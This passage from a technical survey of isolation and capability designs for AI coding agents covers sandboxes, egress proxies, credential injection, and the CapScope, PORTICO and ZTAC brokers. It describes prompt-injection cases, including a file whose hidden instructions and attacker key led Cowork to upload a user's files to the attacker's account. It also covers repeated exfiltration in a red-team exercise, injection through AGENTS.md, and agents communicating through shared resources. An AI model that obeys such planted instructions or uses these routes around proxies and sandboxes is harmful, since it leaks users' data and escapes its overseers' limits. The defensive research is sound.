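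Cursor uses a small, fast model, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The model can open files on the developer's machine, for example to check what a script does before approving it. Cursor warns that this classifier wrongly approves some actions and wrongly rejects others.

An approver that can allow a command to run outside the sandbox is part of the trusted computing base, because the sandbox's limits hold only if the approver decides correctly. This is true of both a tired developer and a classifier, and neither is small enough to verify in Anderson's sense. A company can remove both from the trusted computing base by letting no command run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's strict setting comes close, but a developer can still list particular commands to run outside it. If that list included the test tool, which the agent can edit, code the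 agent writes would run without a sandbox.

### Types of isolation and what they cost

The products also differ in what separates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer. The third column of the table lists the parts, besides the hardware and the settings, that must work correctly to protect the host.

| Isolation | What separates the agent | What must work correctly | Start-up cost | Example |
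|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Rules that the host's kernel applies to a process | The host's kernel and the tool that applies the profile | Very low, for each command | Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on a developer's machine |
| Container with a shared kernel | A separate view of files, processes and network | The host's kernel and the container software | Creating the container, usually once per session | Gemini CLI's Docker option |
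| gVisor | A program that handles many system calls in place of the host's kernel | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel it uses | Creating the container and starting gVisor | Code execution in claude.ai |
| Small virtual machine | A second kernel on minimal virtual hardware | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the host system that runs them | Booting a small system | Docker Sandboxes |
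| Full virtual machine | A second kernel on more complete virtual hardware | The same parts, usually with more virtual devices | Booting a full system | Claude Cowork |

A process sandbox adds little code to the trusted computing base, but the agent's commands run directly on the host's kernel, which is very large. gVisor and virtual machines add more trusted code, but they can improve security because they keep the agent away from much of that kernel.

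Containers also depend on the software that sets them up. Rashidi describes a flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers, that left a file descriptor for a host directory open inside the container. A malicious container could use the descriptor to reach the host's files. In capability terms, the descriptor was a reference the container should not have received. The container's restricted view of the file system did not prevent the attack, because a program with an open descriptor doesn't need to find the directory by name. The developers of runc have since fixed the flaw.

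Inside a virtual machine, some limits may still depend on the virtual machine's own kernel. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, has six main isolation mechanisms. Two are outside that kernel and would still hold if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine. The other four would fail, so Anthropic keeps them simple and relies on the outer two.

Start-up time matters less for an agent than for most software. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the overhead of Claude Code's process sandbox as minimal, apart from slightly slower file operations. This suits a harness that starts a new sandbox for every command. A container or virtual machine takes longer to start, but it can start once and serve the whole repair, and the developer spends most of that time waiting for the model anyway. Restarts are also becoming faster. DeltaBox, a system in Rashidi's survey,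 saves only what has changed since the last saved state, so it can save or restore an agent's environment in a few milliseconds.

The type of isolation doesn't determine how much authority the agent has. Docker Sandboxes runs the agent in a small virtual machine and blocks outgoing network traffic unless a rule allows it. But according to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent has direct access to the developer's working files by default, and its changes appear on the host immediately. A virtual machine with the whole home directory attached would give an agent more authority than a process sandbox limited to one repository.

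### Where the agent loop runs

Cowork's users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. Cowork's first version ran everything, including the agent loop, in a full virtual machine. The machine had access only to the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder, and no process outside it could exempt the agent from these limits. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits, and a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can lead it to run a command without them.

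Under this arrangement, Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and the user couldn't use it to find the cause. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It judged the loss of security to be minimal because the virtual machine still controlled which files and network destinations the executed code could reach.

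That is a fair assessment of the code the agent runs, but the harness now has to be more trustworthy. It runs with the user's privileges and processes model output that a prompt injection may have shaped, which again makes it a deputy of the kind Hardy described. A flaw in the harness would previously have exposed the virtual machine's contents, but can now expose the user's account.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were harder to inspect there and tended to break when the machine was updated, and some needed to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine no longer restricts these servers, so this change probably reduced security more than moving the loop did.

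Keeping the loop inside the sandbox also has drawbacks. The harness must contact its model and save its settings, so a developer who runs all of Claude Code in a process sandbox has to allow connections to the model's provider and writes to Claude Code's settings folder. Commands inside the same sandbox may be able to use that access too. Isolation can also hinder a company's security staff. Their software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the event logs that Anthropic offers instead arrive only after the fact.

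A developer can combine the two placements by running the harness in a virtual machine and each command in a process sandbox inside that machine. The harness can then report a failed command, and a command retried outside the inner sandbox is still confined to the virtual machine. This works less well when the outer layer is an ordinary container, because Claude Code's inner sandbox often needs a weakened mode to run there.

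### How far these designs follow capability principles

These sandboxes resemble capability systems in some respects. A command in a network namespace can't contact a server just by knowing its address, because the command's only route out is the connection to the proxy. Cowork can attach a folder with read-only access, read and write access, or read and write access without deletion, which is a simple form of attenuation.

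The main difference is that the local products grant access by folder and session instead of by task. The repair needs changes to only two or three files, but the agent can change nearly everything in the repository. Exceptions can outlast the task that needed them. In Claude Code, a developer can approve a new host for the rest of the session or for all future sessions. Zed, a code editor with an agent, also lets the developer approve a single action.

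Claude Code's auto mode comes closer to task-level authority. The model lists the hosts a command needs, a classifier reviews the list together with the command, and the approved hosts are available only to that command while it runs. Codex's cloud version starts with a setup stage that can use the network and any secrets the developer has configured. Before the agent starts, the system removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network. Both designs resemble a launcher that gives a new program only the references it needs.

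Companies have a reasonable excuse for granting access to whole folders, because the developer often doesn't know which file is at fault until the agent has investigated. A launcher could start the agent with read-only access to the repository and grant write access to the date parser once the agent has found the error there. Codex already has a read-only mode for the first stage, and its permission profiles can make part of a repository writable and the rest read-only. However, someone would still have to write and approve a profile for each task, which could bring back approval fatigue.

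Broad read access is harder to justify, because tools need to read libraries and certificates from many places but don't need the whole disk. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so a sandboxed command can read cloud keys in the home directory unless the developer forbids it. Under Cursor's default settings, commands can always read `~/.ssh`, the folder that usually holds the developer's SSH keys. Codex's profiles can limit reads to the workspace and the system files that common tools need. Cursor added a similar mode in October 2026, and Claude Code has a setting that blocks most reads outside the working folders. In late 2026, all three products could therefore prevent most of this unneeded access, but none did so by default.

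Blocking the network makes broad read access less dangerous, but a key can still leak through the prompts the harness sends to the model's provider or through the code the agent returns.

A third difference is that the profiles identify files by path. Several complications in the documentation follow from this:

- The same path can mean different things. In Claude Code, a rule that uses `.` refers to the project folder if it is in the project's settings, but to the settings folder itself if it is in the user's.
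- Links can redirect a path. Cowork has to find out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may use it, or a link inside a permitted folder could give access to files elsewhere.
- A rule may miss files that don't exist yet. On Linux, Anthropic's tool for sandboxing a whole process makes its list of protected files once, at launch, so it doesn't protect the settings of a repository that the agent downloads later.

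A capability refers to a particular file or directory regardless of what name is used for it, so the first two problems don't arise. The third would need a different approach, such as giving the agent a new directory object that enforces the rule on everything created inside it.

These products can also let an agent delegate work without reducing the authority that goes with it. Claude Code's sub-agents use the same sandbox configuration as the agent that started them, so a sub-agent that only needs to search the code can also run commands that change it. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, Cursor combines the extra folders in a developer's own settings with those in the project's settings, although neither file can weaken the company's policy or Cursor's fixed protections. A file that arrives with a repository can therefore allow more than the developer intended. Claude Code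 ignores project settings that loosen the sandbox, but only when an administrator or the developer has made the sandbox mandatory in certain ways.

### The case for mature components

Despite these criticisms, a well-tested sandbox with broad rules may be safer in practice than a precise one built from new code. The standard components Anthropic used held up better than its own proxy, and the company attributes this to the long history of attacks those components have survived.

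Rashidi's survey reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin, a 2026 hacking contest, demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only changed what a model wrote or that relied on unsafe modes, so a successful entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. Codex, for example, was vulnerable because it didn't properly neutralise some of its input. The survey also covers a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public repositories, which found 69.0–98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. This is a good reason to let the kernel limit a running process instead of relying on checks of the command's text.

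Anthropic's experience is limited evidence because it comes from one company's incidents and because mature software also fails, as the flaw in runc showed. Rashidi found that researchers had almost never compared isolation designs with capability designs on the same benchmark, so nobody knows how much a more precise design would improve or weaken security.

A launcher can meet most of the repair's needs by using an existing virtual machine or bubblewrap to expose one repository, leave out the home directory and disconnect the network. Developers need new code to grant a single operation on a service or to change the agent's access during the task.

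## Network access, credentials and shared services

Disconnecting an agent from the network is a simple and strong restriction, but some tasks need a connection. For example, if a test fails because of a library bug that is fixed in a newer version, the agent has to download that version. It may also have to fetch a private repository from GitHub, which requires a credential. Data can also leave the environment through each of these connections.

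### How an egress proxy checks a request

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that relays the sandbox's outgoing traffic. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to download the library, the following happens, according to Anthropic's documentation:

1. Environment variables direct common tools, such as `npm` and `curl`, to the proxy. Tools that ignore these variables, such as plain `ssh` and most database drivers, have no other route and fail.
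2. The tool asks the proxy to connect to a host by name.
3. The proxy compares the name with the lists of allowed and denied hosts.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the developer's own machine or to certain other local addresses. One of these belongs to the metadata service on cloud machines, which can give out the machine's credentials.
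5. The proxy opens the connection and relays encrypted data that it can't read.

Codex also blocks addresses on private networks unless the developer lists an exact exception. However, the proxy and network access have separate settings, and OpenAI warns that turning on only network access gives commands unrestricted outbound access.

These checks depend on names, which causes two problems. First, the address behind a name can change between the check and the connection. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk, but eliminating the risk would require connecting only to the address already checked. Second, the sandboxed program supplies the hostname, and the proxy can't confirm that the encrypted request is meant for that host. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

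Such a proxy presents its own certificate to the sandboxed program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. The program accepts the certificate because the operator has configured the sandbox to trust it. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a service that creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps that authority's private key outside the sandbox. Decryption breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate. It also lets the proxy read every password and document that passes through it, so a flaw in the proxy becomes more serious.

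### Domains, requests and accounts

A proxy that reads requests can apply much narrower rules than one that sees only hostnames. Here are four possible rules for fetching the library's source code from GitHub:

| What the rule permits | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|
| Any request to `github.com` | Publish files under any account whose key it has |
| Only requests that download | Fetch any repository it can read, and hide data in the addresses it requests |
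| Only the requests that `git clone` makes for one organisation's repositories | Make those requests with someone else's key |
| Only those requests, and only with this session's token | Fetch any of the organisation's repositories that the token can read |

Each web request has a method, such as GET for fetching or POST for sending. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits Codex's cloud version to GET and two similar methods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a strict mode in Hawk, its system for running evaluations. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, this mode limits requests to named hosts to the same three methods and at most one byte of content.

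An HTTP method is only a rough guide to what a request does. A GET request can carry data in its URL, and 43 characters from a 64-character alphabet are enough to encode a 256-bit key. Conversely, `git clone` sends POST requests although it only reads from the server. Hawk therefore makes an exception for GitHub and two similar sites, so that agents can clone repositories but not push changes.

Rules can also cover the path, the part of a web address after the hostname. Docker's *Organization network access policies* describes rules that match a request's method, path and query parameters, so a company can permit only part of a service. The proxy and the server must interpret the path the same way, or a request could match the rule but reach something the rule wasn't meant to allow. Hawk rewrites each path into a standard form before checking it, then forwards that form to the server.

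Even a rule that precisely limits which paths an agent can request may not limit which account it uses, as METR points out. Hawk can add its own credential to a request, but if the agent puts a different key elsewhere in the request, that key still reaches the server.

### An approved domain and someone else's account

An incident involving Claude Cowork shows why a proxy needs to check which account a request uses as well as its destination. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API to use its model, so the API's domain was on the egress allowlist. The same domain also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. An outside party reported a case in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the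 destination.

The agent received a credential in a file it was allowed to read, so the attacker didn't need to steal one from the user. Any channel that carries text can carry a key, as with the password capabilities discussed earlier.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that checks requests to the company's API and passes on only those carrying the token issued to that machine for the session. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy, so the fix is more convincing against an agent that has only been misled by a prompt injection.

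Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that makes every function reachable at that domain available to the agent, whereas it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. This is a useful correction, but an allowlist entry doesn't fit the strict definition of a capability well. It names a whole service instead of one object, and every process in the sandbox can use it without presenting anything, which is closer to ambient authority. It also covers any function the service's owner adds later. Anthropic's older documentation for Claude Code similarly warns about broad domains such as `github.com`.

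In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code also sent data out over an unblocked connection in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. The exercise repeated a single hostile prompt, so it can't show how often such attacks succeed, but it is good evidence that limits on file and network access must not depend on the model's judgement.

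### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

If the developer's GitHub token is in the sandbox, the agent can read it, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it elsewhere until someone revokes it. Several products avoid this by having the proxy add the credential. In Claude Code, fetching the private library would work like this:

1. The developer marks the token for masking and lists the hosts that may receive it.
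2. The sandboxed command finds a placeholder where it expects the token, and sends the placeholder with its request.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that the host is on both the egress allowlist and the token's own list.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

If the agent prints the placeholder or copies it into its notes, an outsider gains nothing. Anthropic accepts masking rules only from the user's or administrator's settings, so a hostile repository can't control where the proxy sends a token. By default, though, if the developer lists no hosts for a token, the proxy will send it to any host on the allowlist. If a rule for masking part of a file matches nothing, sandboxed commands can usually read the whole file, though a stricter setting prevents this.

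Credentials can also belong to a single sandbox. Cloudflare's proxy can look up a different key for each one. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's credentials. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes secrets that apply to one sandbox and that a developer can remove while the sandbox is running. But if the developer has also stored a global secret for the same service, removing the sandbox's secret brings the global one back into use, so anyone who wants to cut off the agent has to check for both.

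A server's reply can still contain the real credential, for example if an error message repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy searches replies for the custom secrets it has inserted and masks them, but Docker says the proxy can't recognise every form in which a server might return them. METR instead advises operators to name the exact paths that may receive a credential.

Some programs inside the environment need a real key. One example is OpenAI's executor, which connects a customer's own environment to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI advises giving the executor its own key that permits only this connection, separate from the application's key, which can start sessions and use models. Agent-written code that reads the executor's key can then use it only to make that connection.

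### Comparing an injected credential with a capability

The placeholder resembles a position in Dennis and Van Horn's capability list, because it is text that is useless outside the sandbox. The proxy acts like a caretaker: once the host removes the secret, the agent's placeholder stops working.

An injected credential separates the name of a resource from the permission to use it, because the agent names the resource in a web address and the proxy supplies the permission. Suppose the developer's token can read ten private repositories and the agent's repair task needs only one. If a malicious comment leads the agent to request another, the proxy will authenticate that request too. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, because it applies the developer's authority to a name that someone else chose.

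A rule in Hawk can attach a credential only to requests that use particular methods and paths on one host. Such a rule is similar to a wrapper around a capability, but it applies to every process in the sandbox, so the agent can't give its test tool or a sub-agent narrower access than it has itself. This limitation is one reason to use a broker.

SSH, a protocol for secure connections, also lets a sandbox use a key without holding it. Docker can connect the sandbox to the developer's SSH agent, a program on the developer's machine that holds private keys and signs data with them. Sandboxed processes can request signatures but can't copy the key. However, the signatures aren't limited to one repository. A process could use them with any server that accepts the key and that the network rules let it reach, and could sign commits in the developer's name.

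Presigned URLs, which are links that already contain a signature, are closer to capabilities. Hawk uses them for downloading files, and METR's *Security* calls them "short-lived bearer capabilities". Each link grants access to a particular file for a limited time, but anyone who sees the link can use it. An agent could leak one, but this would do much less damage than leaking a general token.

### Packages and datasets for research agents

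Research tasks typically depend on more shared services than a simple repair does. Suppose the date parser prepares training data for a model. After the repair, a researcher asks the agent to repeat an experiment with the corrected data. The agent needs packages, a dataset, a graphics processor (GPU), the records of the earlier experiment and a language model to grade the results.

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes sandboxes for Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework. It classifies isolation by which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the host, and which networks the sandbox can reach. Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends commands into it. Hawk is an evaluation framework built on Inspect. By default, a Hawk sandbox container can reach only the other containers in the same sandbox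 and the cluster's name service.

Access to a package registry often allows uploads as well as downloads. Limiting requests to GET blocks ordinary uploads. Downloading a dataset may also require access to several hosts. METR's documentation lists two extra hosts needed for downloads from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. An operator may be tempted to permit a whole family of domains, which Hawk's strict mode does not allow in its list of named hosts.

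OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing*, from a company that makes coding agents, argues for no outbound path, even through a proxy. The agent would install packages from a private mirror that contains only what it needs, and tests would call mock versions of outside services. This is the strongest of these designs if the operator can list the packages in advance. However, a mirror that fetches missing packages on demand would pass the agent's choices to the public registry, which is the leak Lampson's masking rule is meant to prevent. Agents also shouldn't be able to write to the mirror, or one could leave a harmful package for another.

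Operators who can't prepare a mirror can limit network access to one stage of the work. In Cloudflare's example, a program outside the sandbox opens connections to GitHub and the npm registry, installs the project's packages, and then blocks all web requests. This stage is safest before the sandbox contains private data, because a package's installation script can use the open connection too.

### Accelerators and experiment records

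The GPU in this example weakens the sandbox itself. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, none of Hawk's hardened environments, which keep agents off the host's kernel, can give a sandbox access to a GPU. Hawk's strict mode refuses a task that needs a GPU unless the person configuring the evaluation allows an exception. If they do, the container with the GPU runs directly on the host's kernel, while the sandbox's other containers keep their stronger isolation. METR suggests compensating by removing internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using dedicated machines.

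If an agent can submit its own code to a cluster as a job, its authority includes everything that job can reach. Blocking network access from the agent's sandbox accomplishes little if the job has an open network connection.

An agent that reads experiment records from other runs may find private data or text planted by an attacker, and one that can edit those records can change the evidence people use to judge its work. Hawk restricts people's access to results according to which models they may use, so someone without access to a confidential model can't read its output in the logs.

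Hawk's runs need credentials to store their own records. A service called the token broker issues these to the runner, the trusted program that manages an evaluation from outside the sandbox. The runner can send the broker two tokens, one showing what the user may access and another identifying the job making the request. The broker then issues cloud credentials tied to that job. Without the second token, a run started by someone with broad access could obtain credentials for another experiment's files. Tying credentials to the job addresses a problem like Hardy's, because the user's permissions alone don't show which job they should be used for.

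By default, though, the broker doesn't enforce the second check for requests made with a user's token. If the job token is missing or belongs to another job, the broker logs a warning and may still issue credentials, provided the user's own permissions are sufficient. METR says operators get the full guarantee only after they turn on enforcement.

### Model interfaces

In Hawk, the runner makes every call to the model under test. The sandbox has neither a key for the model's provider nor the address of the gateway that forwards the calls, so code written by the agent can't use the researcher's account to call other models.

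The runner's calls can still give the agent a route to the internet. Some providers run web search, code execution or connections to outside tools on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. The rules also don't apply when the provider fetches an image or file from a web address in a request. METR recommends treating such tools as network access and leaving them off in high-risk evaluations. Hawk's gateway can reject these requests only if the operator has enabled the restriction and the evaluation uses both strict mode and restricted credentials.

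Codex by default searches a stored index of web pages instead of fetching live ones, which makes it harder for an attacker to show the agent a newly published malicious page. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

### Other agents

Agents that work on separate tasks usually need separate permissions. Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates this with two sandboxes on one cluster. A rule tied to the first sandbox's identity lets it clone a GitHub repository, but the same command fails in the second sandbox until an administrator adds a rule for it.

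This separation holds only if the sandboxes can't communicate. If the first agent accepts requests from the second, the second can reach GitHub through it. Hawk's network rules stop one evaluation sample from contacting another, but METR cautions that these rules restrict outgoing traffic and that the area of the cluster the sandboxes share is not itself a boundary. Rules that block direct connections also leave indirect ones open. Two agents that can both read and write the same experiment log, package cache or dataset can communicate through it, however strictly the operator separates their sandboxes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports a finding by METR and Redwood Research that supposedly isolated agents had communicated during an OpenAI evaluation.

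People can create such a channel by accident. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the hostile prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked up the text.

There is little independent research on these defences. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, one concerns network egress and two concern identity and delegated credentials. Most of the designs above come from the documentation of the organisations that built them, which explains how the controls should work but seldom includes test results. The egress paper describes two filters placed between agents. One converts incoming messages into a fixed format to remove manipulative text, and the other limits outgoing information to the level of detail the task requires. In hundreds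 of simulated attacks, the filters substantially reduced the attackers' success, and the agents still performed their tasks.

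## Brokers that check each tool call against a capability

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, was an early design that used capabilities to defend against prompt injection. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other has no tools and extracts values, such as an email address, from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. A prompt injection can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL's designers call the labels capabilities, which they define as "tags assigned to each individual value" (quoted in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). These are not capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's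 sense, because they describe data and don't grant access to anything.

A coding agent usually has to read the code before it can determine what to change, so a plan written in advance suits it poorly. In three systems from 2026, the model can propose any tool call at any time, and the system checks each call against permissions the model can't alter. CapScope gives each agent in a task its own set of capabilities. PORTICO withdraws temporary access when the subtask that needed it ends. ZTAC identifies the file or program a request refers to before deciding whether to allow it.

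### CapScope: separate authority for each agent

Bouras and colleagues' CapScope makes a separate model call before the agent opens any file. The model receives the developer's request and the names of the files in the repository, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into an upper limit on the permissions of every agent in the session.

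A capability in CapScope is a pair (*e*, φ). The effect *e* is reading, writing or executing, and φ is a test on the arguments of a tool call, such as whether a path lies inside `src/`. Three rules control these pairs:

- Mint creates the ceiling, *D* = *P*(*I*), where *I* is the trusted input and *P* is the policy compiled from the prediction.
- Derive gives a sub-agent the part of a requested set *C*′ that lies within the ceiling: Σ = {*c*′ ∈ *C*′ : *c*′ ≼ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}. Here *c*′ ≼ *c* means that both have the same effect and that *c*′ accepts no arguments that *c* would reject. The harness drops the rest of the request.
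- Invoke runs a tool call (*t*, **a**) only if the calling agent's set Σ contains a pair (*e*, φ) for which *e* is the effect of *t* and φ(**a**) is true.

Only mint creates authority, and it runs before the agent reads the repository, so text the agent reads later can't expand that authority. The developer can approve an extra capability during the task, which counts as a new mint. One gap is that the first model call includes file names, which an outsider may have chosen. Bouras and colleagues did not test injections in file names.

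For the date-parsing repair, the ceiling might include reading the repository, writing in `src/` and running `pytest`. An orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, asks a "runner" to run the failing test and a "patcher" to edit the code. The runner can read files and run `pytest`, and the patcher can write. If a doctored test prints an instruction to change a source file, the runner may propose the edit, but the harness refuses it because the runner has no capability for writing. A single policy for the whole task couldn't refuse this edit, because the patcher needs permission to write.

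The experiment had three trials for each combination of four set-ups, five small Python repairs and five places for the injected text, or 300 runs. Every set-up used the same four agents and the same model, Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Set-up | Injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
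| A policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list covered familiar hazards, such as deleting whole folders, and made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary project operations. The shared policy is the most informative comparison. It was also specific to the task, and the system generated it before the agents read any injected text, but it gave every agent all the access the task needed.

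CapScope did not make the model less likely to follow injected instructions. The model proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked it in all but three of these. Blocked actions account for part of the extra time because the model often retried them. The median run took 208 seconds, and five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the mean.

Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two cases, the first model call had left out permission to write the source file. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. The remaining three had passing tests but ran out of time. Overly narrow authority therefore rarely caused failure here, though it probably would more often in a large refactoring, where it is harder to predict which files will need to change.

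All three successful injections came from `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues identify two ways an injection can still succeed. A sub-agent may receive more than its subtask needs, such as a whole folder instead of one file. The injected text may also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, and so which capabilities the sub-agent gets.

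Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a related weakness in CaMeL. When one agent includes a value from untrusted text in its instructions to another, the second agent treats the whole message as a trusted request. They fix this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Injections succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Their worked example shows that the weakness is real, but the small difference between the last two figures suggests that their benchmark seldom triggers it. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

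Bouras and colleagues describe CapScope as a reference monitor, not an object-capability system. The model names a file or command as text instead of choosing an entry from a capability list, and the harness checks whether the agent's capability set covers it. CapScope also doesn't keep files secret, because its command check allows search tools such as `grep`, which can read files outside the agent's permitted folders. The operating system therefore has to protect confidential files.

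### PORTICO: access that ends with the subtask

CapScope's capabilities last for the whole session. *DelegateGuard* (2026) has similar operations for creating, narrowing and checking capabilities, and adds one that revokes a capability and everything derived from it. A system still needs rules for when to revoke. PORTICO, the monitor in Santos-Grueiro's work on coding agents, takes these rules from a contract written before the task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what is always forbidden.

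In the main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test file and the command that runs that test.
2. The model asks to read a note about packaging. The monitor refuses because the contract forbids it.
3. The model requests access to the serialization file. The contract has a rule for this, so the monitor creates handles for reading and writing the file, which the model can use from its next turn.
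4. The model reads and edits the file through these handles.
5. The API test passes. The monitor revokes the handles and removes them from the list of tools the model sees.
6. The model tries an old handle again. The monitor rejects it before anything happens to the file.

The handles resemble Dennis and Van Horn's list positions more closely than CapScope's path checks do. Each handle refers to an entry in the monitor's records that fixes one file and one kind of access, and it works only until its grant ends. If the monitor handles the event that ends the grant before turn *c*, the capability α is absent from the usable set *V*ₜ at every turn *t* ≥ *c*. The model may still have the file's path, but the path alone gives no access. A new grant requires another trusted event, such as approval from a person.

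The model can't close or extend a grant by reporting that a subtask is finished. PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, including the result of a test that the monitor started. That may not be enough for the date-parsing repair, because the agent can edit the tool that runs the tests. If the edited tool always reported a failure, the grant would stay open. The monitor should use its own copy of the test tool, or a time limit.

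In the comparison mentioned earlier, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse old access, while a system without revocation permitted all ten. Both systems issued the same grants at the same turns and completed all ten tasks. In six further cases, a model received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle for a file write, a change to Git's data or a network request. All six actions took effect under the system without revocation, and none did under PORTICO.

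These results confirm that revocation works as intended, but the outcome was almost certain in advance because the two systems differed only in whether they revoked access. The results don't measure how often agents misuse leftover access in ordinary work. In a separate test on 14 tasks in real Python repositories, no agent did anything the contract forbade, even with unrestricted access.

Revocation can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, against 180 for both a fixed allowlist and an ordinary sandbox. Without on-demand grants, the success rate fell from 87% to 21%, so a narrow starting set is practical only if the agent can request more. In 42 additional runs on real repositories, PORTICO completed 31 and the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early, and some models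 didn't request a new one. The lower completion rate is easier to justify when revocation protects a network connection or a publishing key than when it protects a source file whose changes somebody will review.

### ZTAC: the gap between a name and an object

Suppose `docs/example.py` is a symbolic link to the date parser's source file, added so that the documentation always shows the current code. The developer lets the agent edit documentation freely but wants to approve changes to source code. When the agent corrects a comment in `docs/example.py`, a check based on the path treats the file as documentation and allows the edit, but the operating system follows the link and changes the parser's source file.

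This case involved no attack. The check applied to a name, but the edit changed the object the name referred to. Commey finds the same gap in five places: file paths, command options, repository settings, files that other programs run later, and approvals. For instance, a command that normally only reads may have an option that makes it write. An agent under attack makes the problem worse because it can create misleading names itself.

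ZTAC, which stands for Zero-Trust Agent Cells, closes the gap with a broker. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't read the repository, start programs or use the network, and can only send signed requests to the broker. The request to edit `docs/example.py` would go as follows:

1. The broker checks the signature and confirms that this agent may use the editing tool.
2. It follows the link and finds that the request refers to the parser's source file. It records the file's inode, a number by which the operating system identifies a file regardless of its name.
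3. It applies the developer's rules to that source file, which requires approval.
4. It shows the developer the path of the source file instead of the name the agent used. An approval covers this one request on this one file, works once and expires after ten minutes.
5. When the agent resubmits the request with the approval, the broker resolves the name again and checks that the result matches what the developer approved.
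6. It walks to the file one folder at a time and refuses any link it meets on the way. It logs the decision before making the edit and the result afterwards.

The agent still sends a name, as in CapScope, but from the second step onwards the broker works with something close to a capability. This has the main advantage of a capability, which is that nobody can redirect the action to another file by changing what the name refers to after the check. This holds as long as no program outside ZTAC, such as the developer's editor, changes the repository during the request.

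When the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts the program in a second sandbox and generates that sandbox's rules from the same policy. A Python script run by the agent therefore can't read a file that the agent couldn't read through the broker.

Commey tested the design against 74 scripted attacks on a small Python project, and also ran ordinary work through it:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Held for review | Single operations completed | Workflows completed |
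|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| ZTAC without the agent's own sandbox | 12 | 13 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The third row shows a sandbox modeled on those that current products put around shell commands. It failed so often partly because it let programs read any file, and partly because it confined the commands but not the agent.

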